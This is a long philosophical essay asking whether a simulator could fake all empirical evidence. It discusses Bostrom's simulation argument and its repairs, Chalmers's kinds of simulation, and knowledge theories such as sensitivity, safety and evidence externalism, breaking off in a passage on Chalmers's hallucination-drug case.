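# Whether a Simulator Could Fake All Empirical Evidence, and What Follows for the Simulation Hypothesis

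## The simulation hypothesis and what counts as a test of it

The simulation hypothesis is the claim that we are living in a computer simulation. It is a modern form of an old philosophical worry, and the dispute over it is largely about whether anything a person could observe would show it to be true or false.

The philosopher David Chalmers (2022) argues in *Reality+* that nobody can prove they are outside a simulation. His basic reason is that a computer could presumably simulate any evidence they offered. Suppose someone offers a photograph of a forest as proof. The proof works only if light from unsimulated trees entered an unsimulated camera. A good enough computer model of the forest would include the light and the camera, and the print would look the same. Measuring a tree trunk doesn't help, because the tape measure belongs to the same world as the tree. Remembering a walk there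 last summer doesn't help either if whoever runs the computer can also alter memories.

A simulator here is whoever or whatever runs the simulation, whether or not it has aims concerning the people in it. The argument from manufactured evidence generalises the case of the forest. A simulator could control every process that yields empirical knowledge, from eyesight to the testimony of other people, so no observation can rule out every kind of simulation. But many badly made simulations would show obvious faults, and a long run of ordinary days is some evidence against those.

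### What the hypothesis claims

In *Reality+*, Chalmers gives two conditions that he thinks people ordinarily have in mind when they discuss the simulation hypothesis. The simulation must be lifelong, or at least go back as far as we can remember, so a person who entered one yesterday does not count. Somebody must also have designed it, which excludes a program that arose by chance. The lifelong condition affects what evidence is available, because someone who had spent thirty years in base reality (the level of reality that no computer simulates) could compare it with a simulation they entered later, while a lifelong "sim", Chalmers's word for anyone living in a simulation, could not make that comparison.

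Fiction writers had the idea before philosophers named it. Chalmers suggests that the first explicit statement of it may be in James Gunn's 1955 story "The Naked Sky", whose characters have apparently destroyed the machines that kept people in pleasant dreams. The sky melts in front of them, and they still cannot tell whether they have won or are dreaming that they won.

### Bostrom's simulation argument

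People often run the hypothesis together with the simulation argument, which is a piece of reasoning about probabilities with a weaker conclusion. Nick Bostrom, then a philosopher at Oxford, published it in 2003. Bostrom (2003), in *Are you living in a computer simulation?*, argues that at least one of these statements is true:

1. Almost no civilizations at our level of development survive to reach technological maturity, the stage at which they have most of the technologies that physical law allows.
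2. Almost no mature civilizations are interested in running many simulations of their ancestors.
3. We are almost certainly living in a simulation.

Bostrom does not say which of the argument's three propositions is true. He points out in *The Simulation Argument FAQ* (Bostrom, 2025) that someone who is sure that civilizations destroy themselves can accept the whole argument and still reject the simulation hypothesis.

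The three statements come out of a headcount, which Bostrom writes as a formula:

f = fP·fI·N / (fP·fI·N + 1)

Here f is the fraction of all observers with human-type experiences who live in simulations, and fP is the fraction of human-level civilizations that reach maturity. The fraction fI covers mature civilizations that are interested in running ancestor-simulations, or that at least contain some individuals with the interest and the means. N is the average number of ancestor-simulations an interested civilization runs. Bostrom defines an ancestor-simulation as one that replays the entire mental history of a civilization up to maturity.

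Bostrom states the formula without deriving it, but Chalmers reconstructs the reasoning in the *Online Appendices for Reality+*. If H is the average number of people who live in a civilization before it matures, each civilization contributes, on average, H unsimulated people and fP·fI·N·H simulated ones, since every ancestor-simulation contains the whole earlier population again. The simulated fraction is the number of simulated people divided by the total number of people, so H cancels, leaving a 1 in the denominator for the original history.

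Suppose that one civilization in ten matures, that one mature civilization in ten takes an interest, and that each interested civilization runs a million simulations. Then fP·fI·N is 0.1 × 0.1 × 1,000,000, or 10,000 simulated histories for every unsimulated one, and f is 10,000/10,001, or about 0.9999. For f to fall to one half, the product would have to be 1. With fP and N unchanged, that would mean only one mature civilization in 100,000 took an interest. Bostrom expects N to be far larger than a million, because he estimates that a planet-mass computer could run an ancestor-simulation in one second using less than a millionth of its capacity. If N is that large, at least one of the three alternatives must hold: fP is close to zero, fI is close to zero, or f is close to 1.

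Bostrom uses what he calls a bland indifference principle to turn a headcount of sims and non-sims into a credence, a degree of belief expressed as a probability. Under this principle, if you know that a fraction x of observers like you are sims, and you have no information about which group you belong to, your credence that you are a sim should be x. He compares this to carrying a stretch of DNA that a known percentage of people have and that has no noticeable effects. Until you are tested, your credence that you carry it should be that percentage. Because the principle applies only when you have no information about which group you belong to, evidence could move your credence away from x if sims and non-sims would observe it with different frequency.

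The formula also contained a mistake, which Bostrom and the mathematician Marcin Kulczycki found eight years later. *A Patch for the Simulation Argument* (Bostrom and Kulczycki, 2011) shows that H cancels only if the civilizations that run simulations had roughly as many people before maturing as the ones that do not run them. If one gigantic civilization never matured, while many others matured early and simulated their short pasts, most people could live outside simulations even though nearly every civilization matured and ran some. One repair is to assume that the populations do not differ by an astronomical factor. If the assumption allows a factor of a million, and simulating civilizations typically had 100 billion people before maturity, the others would need to average more than 100 million billion people to violate it. That is 20 billion people at a time for some 100 million years.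 The other repair compares only people at the same point in history. If people are ranked by how close their birth was to the building of the first one-megahertz processor, each history that gets that far has exactly one person with rank one billion, however many people it contains.

Both repairs look sound to me-free arithmetic, but Chalmers has objections that arithmetic does not meet.

The arithmetic holds once repaired, and Chalmers's objections concern what it leaves out. The formula omits humanlike beings who are neither early humans nor sims, such as robots in an unsimulated world, and concluding that sims outnumber them requires a further assumption. Bostrom also assumes that a computer running a detailed enough copy of a brain's processes would be conscious. Rather than assume this, Chalmers would conclude that we should be highly confident that either we are sims or something prevents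 sims like us from becoming the majority. One possible obstacle is that sims cannot be conscious.

Bostrom claims much less than the 0.9999 in the worked example. In 2003 he suggested dividing one's credence roughly evenly among the three alternatives. He now says there is a "substantial probability" that we are simulated, but declines to give a number.

### Kinds of simulation, and what each lets a simulator control

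Chalmers's *Can We Prove the World Isn't a Simulation?*, a Nautilus excerpt from his book, sorts simulations in several ways, and the differences affect how much a simulator would have to fake.

A biosim has a biological brain outside the simulation. Neo in *The Matrix* (1999) starts out as a biosim, because his body lies in a pod while a computer feeds his senses. A pure sim is entirely simulated, including its brain. The simulator controls everything a biosim senses, including every instrument reading and conversation. But a biosim remembers and reasons with living tissue that the program does not run, so the simulator would have to interfere with the brain to alter its memory or reasoning. A pure sim's memories are data in the same machine that runs the rest of the simulated world, so the simulator can in principle read and rewrite them directly.

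The distinction also matters for people who think that only living tissue can be conscious. Chalmers explains in Nautilus' *The Simulated World According to David Chalmers* (2022) that such a person could take being conscious as a reason to rule out being a pure sim, but not a biosim. Something a person knows directly might then exclude a whole class of simulations, which is rare, but this depends on a disputed theory of consciousness. Bostrom's argument from the number of simulated people favours pure sims. Chalmers (2024) notes in *Taking the simulation hypothesis seriously* that they are probably easier to make in large numbers than biosims, which each need a brain. The version of the hypothesis with the most statistical support is therefore the one in which the simulator has the most control.

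A global simulation models a whole universe in detail, and a local one models only a part, perhaps one city or the Earth. In a global simulation, an astronomer's telescope collects simulated light from a simulated star, so the simulator doesn't have to invent the result. The simulator of a local world must supply whatever crosses its boundary. In Chalmers's example, the far side of the Moon could stay a rough sketch until a spacecraft went to photograph it. Local simulations need much less computing power, but the simulator has to invent more and keep more consistent.

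A perfect simulation follows all the laws of physics, while an imperfect one allows approximations and exceptions. An imperfect simulation might leave traces that physicists could find, unless the simulator hid them. The inhabitants of a perfect simulation would see what they would have seen in the corresponding unsimulated world, even if the simulator had no interest in deceiving them. Evidence can therefore fail to reveal a simulation either because the simulation is perfect or because a concealing simulator, one who is able and willing to keep sims from finding out, interferes with the evidence.

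### Falsification, confirmation and likelihood

A hypothesis is falsifiable if some possible observation would contradict it. "All swans are white" is falsifiable because a single black swan would contradict it. Karl Popper, the philosopher who made falsifiability the mark of a scientific theory, pointed out in *The Logic of Scientific Discovery* (1934) that bare claims of existence can be verified but not falsified. Finding one black swan proves that a black swan exists, but no failed search, however long, can refute the claim, since the bird may be somewhere nobody has looked.

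The simulation hypothesis has this form, since it asserts that a computer outside everything we can inspect runs our world. But Popper's asymmetry holds only for bare existence claims. We can easily refute "There is a black swan on this pond now" by searching the pond, and we can refute a version of the simulation hypothesis in the same way if it predicts a particular flaw in our physics.

Finding evidence that we are in a simulation would also be less conclusive than finding what we were looking for in the swan example. If simulators showed us the world's source code or turned the Sydney Harbour Bridge upside down in the air, Chalmers would probably be convinced, but he grants that wizards in an unsimulated magical world could produce the same display. Such a display would confirm the hypothesis only in a weaker sense than Popper's, by raising its probability without settling the matter.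 Bostrom has this weaker sense in mind when he calls the hypothesis testable. He argues that if our civilization came close to technological maturity without meeting any great danger, the extinction alternative would become less probable and the other two more probable.

How far an observation should change a credence depends on the likelihood of each hypothesis, which is the probability of making that observation if the hypothesis is true. If a smoke alarm sounds in 95 per cent of fires and on 1 per cent of nights without one, then hearing it favours fire by 95 to 1. The probability of a fire is still lower than 95 per cent, because fires are rare, but people often confuse the two figures. An alarm that sounded equally often with and without a fire would be no evidence either way. Similarly, the photograph of the forest is equally probable in a real world and in a perfect simulation of the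 same world, so a person who looks at it should keep whatever credence they had before.

Every test also depends on assumptions about how the result reached the person using it. A physicist who rejects a theory because of a measurement assumes that the detector worked and that the record is the one it produced. Other measurements can usually check those assumptions, but the argument from manufactured evidence casts doubt on all of those measurements at once.

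### Dreams, demons and brains in vats

The worry is much older than computers. The Chinese philosopher Zhuangzi, around 300 BCE, told of waking from a dream of being a butterfly and not knowing whether he was now a butterfly dreaming of being Zhuangzi. René Descartes, in the *Meditations* of 1641, asked how he could know that he was not dreaming, and then how he could know that no evil demon was deceiving him about everything outside his mind. Twentieth-century philosophers replaced the demon with a scientist who keeps a brain alive in a vat and feeds it signals from a computer. In Chalmers's terms, the brain is a biosim.

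Their inventors meant all of these as sceptical scenarios, in which our experiences would be the same but many of our ordinary beliefs would be false. In *Précis of Reality+*, Chalmers restates the argument they support in two steps: you cannot know that you are not in a simulation, and if you cannot know that, you cannot know anything about the external world. He accepts the first step but rejects the second, because he holds that tables in a simulation would still be real tables.

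Bostrom denies that his argument belongs to this family. A sceptic starts from doubt and demands a reason to give it up, whereas Bostrom grants that the world is much as we take it to be, then argues from what we know about computing that we should raise our credence in his three-way conclusion. He says that if a few brains in vats existed somewhere in an infinite universe, we could not be strictly certain of not being among them, but we would have no serious reason to worry so long as they were a tiny proportion. His argument therefore depends on the proportion of simulated minds, which only empirical premises can supply. Unlike Descartes, who needed no facts about the world to raise his doubt, Bostrom needs several, chiefly about how much computation matter can perform, and they come from the same instruments and records that a simulator might control.

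## How a simulator could manufacture evidence

Instruments and records are only part of what a simulator might control. An astronomer's picture also has to reach somebody's eyes, stay in their memory and pass from one person to another. The argument from manufactured evidence covers the whole route, and it has four steps:

1. Empirical knowledge depends on processes that connect a person to the part of the world they know about.
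2. If that person lives in a simulation, those processes run on the simulator's machine or pass through it.
3. Whoever controls the machine can set what the processes deliver.
4. So whatever evidence a person has, someone in a simulation could have the same evidence.

"Evidence" in the last step means all of a person's evidence taken together. A forger who can fake a passport and a birth certificate may still fail to make them agree. A simulator has to make far more evidence agree, but it produces all of that evidence, as well as the person who checks it and that person's senses. How much computing this would take is a separate question.

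Scientists normally guard against a faulty instrument by using a second one. If each of two cameras has a 1 in 100 chance of recording a crater that isn't there, and their faults are independent, the chance that both make the mistake is 1 in 10,000. In a simulation the faults need not be independent, because the same simulator can set both outputs. Adding more cameras wouldn't help, since the simulator could set their outputs too.

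### What the machine would have to produce

The step about control assumes that a machine could produce the necessary outputs. Chalmers argues for this case by case in Nautilus, starting with the forest and moving on to things that seem harder to fake. He argues that a cat is a biological system, and that a computer could probably simulate biological mechanisms. He extends the argument to the creative or loving behaviour of other people, since the human brain causes that behaviour and seems to be a complicated machine. He also applies it to a person's own body, with its hunger, pain and weight, because a simulated body that sent exactly the same signals to the brain would feel no different.

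Chalmers finds consciousness harder, and sets it aside by switching to biosims, whose living brains are presumably conscious like ours. The switch is fair, because the argument requires only that some kind of simulation could contain the evidence. His treatment of the cat and the friends is more open to dispute, since it assumes that a computer can reproduce whatever a brain does. If a computer can't, a simulator could still connect many biosims to one simulated world. The friends would then be real people with the same false surroundings, and the cat could be a real animal connected in the same way.

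McCabe (2018), in *Universe creation on a computer*, objects that claims about what a machine can do to a brain are empirical and may be false. In his example, a scientist kidnaps a thirty-year-old man, connects his brain to a computer and leaves his memories intact. To fool the man, the computer must reproduce the world he remembers, including its laws and the workings of its nervous systems. But then the man can study brains in the illusory world and learn how his real brain works. He might discover that no artificial stimulation could produce experience like his, and so learn that he is not a brain in a vat.

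McCabe grants that this defence fails for a man who has had illusory experiences since birth, or whose real memories the scientist has replaced. That man's illusory world need not resemble the real one, so he may learn nothing about his real brain from its neuroscience. The simulation hypothesis concerns such cases because it supposes that the simulation is lifelong. It still assumes that someone, somewhere, could supply a lifetime of experience or replace a person's memories, and McCabe thinks this is hard to settle from the inside. Chalmers's cases make the assumption plausible but don't prove it.

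### One photograph, from the Moon to a conclusion

Suppose a spacecraft photographs the far side of the Moon, and an astronomer concludes that there is a large crater near its centre. Her conclusion depends on the Moon, the camera, the data file, her eyesight, her memory, her colleagues' reports and her reasoning. A simulator could run all of these faithfully. In a perfect global simulation, the machine would have been computing the crater all along, so nobody would need to tamper with anything.

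A shortcut simulation uses simplified models and adds detail only where someone might observe it. In such a simulation, the far side of the Moon could start as the rough sketch that Chalmers describes. Bostrom suggested in 2003 that a simulator could use highly compressed descriptions of distant objects, accurate only in the properties that people can observe from Earth or from spacecraft in the solar system. The simulator would have to add craters before a spacecraft arrived to photograph them. Bostrom supposes that a simulator could track every human's beliefs in detail, and so could tell when somebody was about to look at something. A Moon mission would give years of notice. Once added, the craters would have to stay where they were, because a later spacecraft might photograph them again.

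If a simulator added a crater to the simulated Moon last month, an astronomer's photograph would still accurately show the crater and its location. She would be wrong only if she inferred that an impact made it billions of years ago.

The simulator could also leave the far side of the Moon blank and doctor the picture. A digital camera records the brightness of each point as a number. The simulator could write 140 where the sensor would have registered 90, and keep changing numbers until the picture showed a crater that did not exist even in the machine's own description of the Moon. Bostrom describes this kind of interference in his 2025 FAQ, in response to journalists who had reported proof that we are not in a simulation. Their reports were based on two physicists' attempt to show that classical computers cannot efficiently simulate certain quantum systems. Bostrom answers that simulators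 could use quantum computers, or could generate patterns realistic enough for human brains without simulating the physics faithfully, if necessary by "manipulating readings from measurement devices and data files".

Tampering with the file after it reached Earth would take more care. Engineers keep copies and compare them using a checksum, a short number calculated from the whole file that almost always changes if the contents do. The simulator would have to change the copies and the checksums as well. In 2003, Bostrom suggested that a simulator could improvise most microscopic detail, but he made an exception for computers. They use unobserved microscopic events to produce results that people can check, so he thought a simulation might have to represent them continuously, down to their individual logic elements. A simulator who represented the astronomer's computer in this detail could still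 change the data it stored.

The simulator has another chance to fake the picture when she opens the file. If she is a pure sim, it could ignore the screen and directly set the activity of the simulated nerves that carry signals from her eyes. Bostrom estimates that the human senses carry at most about 10⁸ bits per second, or some 12 megabytes per second. He puts the processing in a whole brain at 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁷ operations per second, so the sensory signals would add little to the work of simulating her. By 2025 he was also suggesting that simulators with access to her mental states might be able to anticipate where she was about to look. This method requires no Moon, camera or file, but the simulator has to repeat it for everyone who looks.

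Suppose a mistake gets through, and she sees a perfectly straight line where the detailed part of the Moon meets the sketch. The simulator could edit her brain so that she remembered an ordinary landscape, as Bostrom proposed in 2003 for anyone who became aware of an anomaly. He also considered simulators who leave out whole stretches of a life and supply false memories of them, so the astronomer might remember an afternoon with the photograph that never took place. In 2025 he pointed out that dreamers usually fail to realise they are dreaming, even when the dream is full of fantastic anomalies. A simulator might therefore only need to stop her from finding the straight line odd, and could leave her memory of it intact.

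Editing her brain would not erase the note she scribbled or the message she sent to a friend. Bostrom's alternative is to return to a saved state and rerun the simulation without the mistake, so that she never sees the line or writes the note. But a machine can restore only what it has stored, so if she were a biosim, her living brain would still remember the first run unless the simulator could restore that too. Going back is therefore simpler with pure sims.

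She might ask her colleagues whether they see the crater too. If the simulator has doctored the file, they will honestly say yes without the simulator altering their minds, because they are looking at the same false picture. The simulator could also fake the colleagues. In *Innocence Lost* (2002), the philosopher Barry Dainton distinguishes communal simulations, in which several people with their own minds share a world, from individual ones, in which the other people are only part of the simulated environment. Bostrom calls these simulated others "shadow-people", though he doubts that anything could behave exactly like a human being without being conscious.

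The philosopher Grace Helton argues that simulators might prefer extras without minds, because they could take fewer resources to run or be more ethical to use. Chalmers, in *The Simulation Hypothesis* (2024), takes this seriously but points out that counting simulations is different from counting people. He imagines one simulation with a billion conscious inhabitants, and a million simulations that each contain one conscious person and 999,999,999 mindless ones. The first simulation has a thousand times as many conscious people as all the others combined. The astronomer could accept this as a reason to think that her colleagues probably have minds, but their reports could still be wrong, since conscious people can be fooled by a doctored photograph.

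Finally, she reasons from the picture to the crater. A simulator can usually leave this process alone, because sound reasoning from a false picture leads to a false conclusion. Dainton describes a more thorough kind of control, a passive simulation, in which a program determines all of a person's experience in advance, including every conscious decision. The astronomer would feel as if she were studying the picture and making up her mind, but the program would have fixed her conclusion before she saw it. He also describes simulations that replace a person's memories, beliefs and personality with artificial ones. He calls the people in these simulations doubly deceived, because they are wrong about their own minds as well as their surroundings.

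### Where "all" goes too far

Not every simulator could do everything on this list. If the astronomer is a biosim, the machine may be unable to alter her memory or reasoning. Dainton calls a simulation partial if it gives a person an artificial environment but leaves their original psychology in place. To change their psychology as well, the simulator would need further equipment, such as the implants he imagines, which could make false memories temporarily override real ones. The claim that all the relevant processes run on the machine or pass through it is therefore true of pure sims, but it applies to biosims only if the equipment can also alter memory and reasoning.

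A biosim's brain could also reveal the simulation. *A Puzzle about Further Facts* (2018) imagines a woman, Fonda, standing in a laboratory while experiencing a simulated universe. If she searched that universe for whatever produces her thoughts, she might find no physical structure capable of it and conclude that the structure lay outside the universe she could observe. The simulator could prevent this by putting what looked like brains inside the simulated bodies. In the paper's version, a scanner in the laboratory reads Fonda's real brain. The simulated brain of Alpha, an agent in the simulation, reflects what the scanner finds, so even a brain scan performed inside the simulation would look right.

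Pure sims don't create this problem, since their simulated brains really produce their thoughts. The philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith (2023) points out that feeding living bodies would take resources. This is one more reason to expect that most sims would be pure.

The four steps, as they stand, don't apply to arithmetic and logic, because they concern only empirical knowledge. People find out that 17 × 24 is 408 by reasoning rather than observation, but a simulator might edit their reasoning too. It could make the astronomer feel certain that the answer was 418 and repeat the same mistake whenever she checked. She would still be wrong, because a simulator can't change what 17 × 24 equals, although it can change facts about the simulated Moon by adding a crater to it.

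Descartes made a similar point about God in the *First Meditation*. He first treated arithmetic as safe from doubt, because two and three make five whether he is awake or asleep. Then he asked how he knew that an all-powerful God had not made him go wrong every time he added two and three or counted the sides of a square. The evil spirit he introduces a little later creates illusions mainly of physical things, including the sky, the earth, colours, sounds and his own body. A simulator who only feeds a biosim's senses could produce roughly these illusions. Editing a pure sim's thinking is closer to the power that Descartes feared in God, and anybody who takes this possibility seriously must also distrust the reasoning that led them to it.

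Some mathematical beliefs do fall within the four steps. A person who reads 408 off a calculator relies on an instrument, and one who learned it from a teacher relies on testimony. Even someone who works through a long proof relies on memory of the earlier lines.

Stephen Carr goes further in *The Simulation Hypothesis and the Crisis of Epistemological Certainty*, an undated paper by an independent scholar. He suggests that mathematical truths might be necessary inside our simulation but contingent from the standpoint of base reality. This confuses control over what people calculate with control over the right answer. If a programmer writes software that prints 5 for 2 + 2, the software is wrong and the sum is still 4. Carr exempts the law of non-contradiction because any simulation needs it to function. That reason also applies to arithmetic, since a computer that could not do arithmetic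 would have trouble running a simulation.

A simulator may have complete control over someone's present experience and still be unable to fake it. In his second meditation, Descartes supposes that he is asleep and that the light he sees and the heat he feels are therefore unreal. He still seems to see and feel them, and he writes of this seeming, "This cannot be false." Similarly, if a simulator makes the astronomer seem to see a crater, she really does seem to see one. Dainton likewise counts simulated experiences as real experiences.

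The exemption covers very little. If she thinks the crater looks darker than it did a minute ago, she is relying on memory. Bostrom mentions a far-fetched solution to the problem of evil, in which nobody has ever suffered and simulators have planted all our memories of suffering. He adds that a person can take this seriously only while they are not suffering. A headache refutes the idea only while it lasts, because the memory of it could have been planted.

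So the argument covers empirical knowledge of anything beyond present experience, including the Moon, the past, other people and one's own body. The exception is knowledge of how things seem at this moment, if that counts as empirical.

### What follows from the argument

People draw at least three conclusions from the possibility of manufactured evidence: that no evidence rules out every simulation, that no evidence bears on whether we are in one, and that we have no empirical knowledge. Only the first follows from the four steps. If someone in a simulation could have all the evidence you have, then your evidence cannot rule out every simulation.

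Even the discovery that our universe has uncomputable physics, meaning behaviour that no step-by-step procedure could work out in general, would not rule out a simulator. In *On whether we’re living in a simulation*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson argues that the universe outside might have uncomputable physics too. He says we would learn something profound about any mechanism capable of simulating our world, but not whether one existed. A simulator might not even need uncomputable physics, because physicists can only ever make a finite number of measurements, and an ordinary computer can store any finite list of results and produce each one when it is needed.

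*A Bayesian Approach to the Simulation Argument* (2020) reaches a similar conclusion about physical arguments in general. Anyone who argues from physics that our universe cannot be simulated must allow that our observations, and the physics we base on them, may themselves be simulated. The paper reports the suggestion that physical arguments therefore cannot convincingly reject the simulation argument. This is right if rejecting it means ruling out every kind of simulation, but a physical argument could still count against some kinds.

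The conclusion that no evidence bears on the question would require a further premise, that every observation is exactly as probable if we are in a simulation as if we are not. The four steps concern only what could happen in some simulation, not how often it would happen. If half of all simulations show their inhabitants an unmistakable fault in a given century, and unsimulated worlds produce something equally convincing in one century out of a hundred, then a century with no such fault has a probability of 0.5 if we are simulated and 0.99 if we are not. Such a century favours the unsimulated world by about 2 to 1, even though half of all simulations would have looked the same.

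The missing premise would be true if every simulation were perfect, or if every simulator were determined to conceal the simulation and good at it. Nobody has shown either. Bostrom believes that simulators could easily keep us ignorant if they wanted to, but he also lists observations that would reveal a simulation, such as a window popping up in front of you with a message saying that you are in one. *A Puzzle about Further Facts* reports that the philosopher Ned Markosian argued in 2014 that all our evidence favours a real external world, and that a major glitch would be evidence for being a brain in a vat. His view that ordinary experience is evidence against being a brain in a vat is controversial, since a good enough vat would produce the same experience. But the four steps give no reason to deny that a major glitch would be evidence for it.

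The four steps contain no premises about knowledge, so they cannot by themselves show that we have no empirical knowledge. One way to reach that conclusion is to add two assumptions: that a person knows something only if their evidence rules out every situation in which they would be wrong, and that people in simulations are wrong about the world around them. Many philosophers reject the first assumption. Chalmers rejects the second because he thinks simulated tables are real tables, a view he calls simulation realism. On this view, the tables would be digital, but most of our ordinary beliefs about them would be true.

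Whether simulation realism can rescue the astronomer's belief depends on what the simulator did. If the machine has been computing the crater all along, or added it before the spacecraft arrived, the simulated Moon has a crater and her belief is true. If the simulator only changed the numbers in the camera, there is no digital crater, so her belief is false even if digital objects are real. Chalmers accepts something close to this in the *Online Appendices for Reality+*. He grants that simulations are likely to mislead their inhabitants in some respects, and that one could turn the simulation argument into a case for scepticism about certain kinds of scientific knowledge, but he denies that this leads to scepticism about everything.

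Carr describes a "verification paradox", in which any test of whether reality is simulated assumes that the systems being tested are reliable. He concludes that even replicating experiments becomes questionable. He is right that every test relies on instruments that a simulator might have altered. But if an experiment gives the same result in forty laboratories, the possibility of interference is no reason to think that someone interfered with any of them. To support his conclusion, Carr would need evidence that simulators often alter results, or an argument that knowledge requires ruling out the possibility.

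Manufactured evidence can also be accurate. Dainton imagines people in the future taking virtual trips to the early twenty-first century, with false memories that make them believe they live there. A visitor who looked at a faithful copy of a genuine photograph of the Moon would be wrong about the date and about where the picture came from, but right about the location of a crater it showed.

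## Whether knowledge survives if its sources could have been faked

A thermometer outside Anna's kitchen window reads 4 °C. She looks at it and correctly concludes that it is 4 °C outside. Her neighbour could have warmed the bulb with a lighter before she looked, but he was away all week and has never touched it.

Most people would say Anna knows the temperature. Somebody could have interfered with almost any instrument, document or witness. If that possibility destroyed knowledge, hardly anyone would know anything, whether or not they lived in a simulation. How close the interference came to happening seems to matter more. Suppose the neighbour tossed a coin every morning, warmed the bulb on heads, and got tails today. Anna would still be right about the temperature, but many people would hesitate to say she knew it.

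A sceptic can answer that the thermometer is too easy a case. Anna has some idea how rarely neighbours tamper with thermometers, and she could check the reading against a second one. Nobody has comparable information about simulators, and a simulator could fake the second reading too. The comparison therefore helps only if Anna can know the temperature just because the thermometer works and nobody has tampered with it, even if she has no independent grounds for trusting it. Philosophers who think she can are externalists about knowledge. They hold that whether a person knows something can depend on facts she couldn't discover by reflection. Internalists think she also needs grounds she can recognise as grounds.

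### Hands against simulations

Birch (2020), in *G. E. Moore's hands vs radical scepticism*, sets out the sceptic's argument with two premises: I don't know that I'm not simulated, and if I don't know that, I don't know that I have two human hands. It follows that I don't know that I have two human hands. The hands stand in for nearly everything people ordinarily think they know about the world.

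The second premise rests on a principle called closure. If a person knows one thing, and knows that it entails another, she can come to know the other by deducing it. Having human hands seems to entail not being simulated, provided that simulated hands are not human hands. So if a person can't know that she is not simulated, she doesn't know that she has human hands.

The Cambridge philosopher G. E. Moore reversed the same argument. Moore was responding to the possibility that he was dreaming, but Birch adapts his reply to simulations by arguing that I know I have two human hands, so I know that I'm not simulated. Both arguments are valid and use closure, so the choice between them depends on whether "I don't know that I'm not simulated" has more support than "I know that I have hands". Birch can't find the extra support, and he calls the result a stalemate. The logical possibility of a simulation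 doesn't settle the matter, because it is also logically possible that I am in intense pain right now, and I know that I'm not. The lack of a proof doesn't settle it either, since Moore thought that people could know things they couldn't prove. Birch adds that Bostrom's statistics can't help the sceptic, because they presuppose a good deal of knowledge about the external world.

In the comments below Birch's article, a reader who had published on Moore objected that the method proves too much. An idealist could hold up two hands to prove that the world is immaterial, and someone who believes the world is virtual could do the same to prove that view. The objection is good, because common sense supports the claim that people have hands much more firmly than any claim about what hands ultimately are. Breaking the stalemate takes an account of what knowledge requires.

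### Reliability, sensitivity and safety

According to Alvin Goldman's reliabilism, which he set out in the 1970s, a belief is justified if it comes from a process that tends to produce true beliefs, such as good eyesight in daylight. Anna's belief about the temperature is justified because reading a working thermometer usually gives the right answer. If she lives in an unsimulated world, her belief that she has hands is justified too. If she then deduces that she isn't simulated, she reasons validly from something she knows, so a simple reliabilist would say that she knows this as well.

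But if Anna is simulated, and simulated hands are not hands, she knows neither thing, although she would feel just as sure. Reliabilism explains how someone could have knowledge without first refuting the sceptic, but Anna can't use it to find out whether she has such knowledge. Critics also think it makes some knowledge too easy to get. Anna could read the thermometer fifty times, use each reading to find out the temperature, note that the reading and the temperature agreed, and conclude that the thermometer had been right every time. Each step would come from a reliable process, but she would not have tested the thermometer.

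Reliabilists also have to say which process's reliability they are measuring. Reading a thermometer is generally reliable, but it gives the right temperature only about half the time if a man next door tosses a coin to decide whether to warm the thermometer. Similarly, eyesight may be nearly perfect among people in base reality but unreliable across everyone with similar experiences, if most of them are sims whose visual beliefs are false. Goldman discussed a driver who looks at a real barn in a district full of barn façades. The driver correctly believes that he sees a barn, but Goldman denied that he knows it, because he could so easily have been looking at a façade.

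Under Robert Nozick's sensitivity condition, from 1981, a person knows something only if, had it been false, she would not have believed it by the same method. Philosophers assess such conditionals by changing the actual world as little as possible. If it had not been 4 °C, the thermometer would have shown a different figure. If Anna had lost her hands, it would probably have been in an accident, and she would have noticed. But if she had lived her whole life in a perfect simulation, she would still have believed that she was not in one. Nozick concluded that people can know they have hands without knowing that they are not in such a simulation, which required him to give up closure.

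Some beliefs about simulations pass Nozick's test. For example, Anna believes that she isn't in a simulation that opened a message window in front of everybody this morning. If she were in one, she would have seen the window and wouldn't hold the belief. But her belief that she isn't in a simulation that looks exactly like what she experiences fails the test.

Giving up closure is hard to accept, since it means that Anna can know she has hands, know that no sim has hands, and still not know whether she is a sim. The condition also seems too strict. Ernest Sosa, who defends the rival safety condition, described a man who drops a rubbish bag down the chute in his apartment building and believes that it will soon be in the basement. The man seems to know this, even though he would have believed the same thing if the bag had caught on the way down.

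A belief is safe if the person could not easily have held a relevantly similar false belief. *Unreasonable knowledge* (Lasonen Aarnio 2010) illustrates this with a stopped clock that happens to show the right time. Anyone who trusts it could easily have looked a few minutes later and been wrong, so the belief is unsafe and does not count as knowledge. Anna's belief about the temperature is likewise unsafe if her neighbour's coin could just as well have come up heads, but it is safe if he is away.

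Whether Anna's belief that she has hands is safe depends on how easily she could have been in a simulation. If she isn't in one and couldn't easily have been, that belief is safe, and so is her belief that she isn't simulated. A safety theorist can therefore say she knows both, and keep closure for these two beliefs.

A large number of sims would not by itself make a simulation a close possibility. If nine in ten thermometers at the shop are faulty and Anna picks a good one without looking, she could easily have picked a bad one. But no similar random choice placed her in her world. If she is an ordinary human being in base reality, with two human parents, it is hard to see how she could easily have been a program on a computer that somebody builds a thousand years later. A safety theorist who also counted the errors of other people with similar experiences might disagree, and the meaning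 of "easily" does not settle the disagreement.

### Evidence that a sim would lack

The argument from manufactured evidence concludes that someone in a simulation could have the same evidence as anyone else. Externalists about evidence deny this. Timothy Williamson, an Oxford philosopher, identifies a person's evidence with what she knows, so someone hallucinating a dagger lacks some of the evidence that someone seeing one has. The two may be unable to tell their situations apart, but Williamson replies that people don't always know what their evidence is.

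Brian Weatherson's *Are You a Sim?* (2003) applies this view of evidence to Bostrom's argument. If evidence includes the objects that people perceive, a human who sees a table has different evidence from a sim who has the same experience. Weatherson also reaches this conclusion from W. V. O. Quine's view that evidence consists of the stimulation of the sense organs, because a sim without eyes can't have the irritation of its eyes as evidence. On either view, Anna's evidence could entail that she is not simulated, and that evidence would support her knowledge that she has hands.

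Weatherson concludes only that people may reasonably be confident of being human, even if they know that most humanlike beings are sims. He doesn't claim that they ought to be. He thinks Bostrom needs the premise that all of a person's evidence is probabilistically independent of whether she is a sim, and that Bostrom hasn't justified it.

### When most people like you are deceived

Chalmers replies with a series of cases in which the frequency of deception is known. In one, a reliable authority tells you that half the people in the world, selected at random, have just received a drug that makes them hallucinate a normal scene without noticing. You seem to see a cat. In fact you have not had the drug, and the cat is there. An externalist could say that the real cat is part of your evidence, so you should be very confident that you are seeing one. Chalmers finds this clearly wrong and thinks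 you should be only 50 per cent confident.

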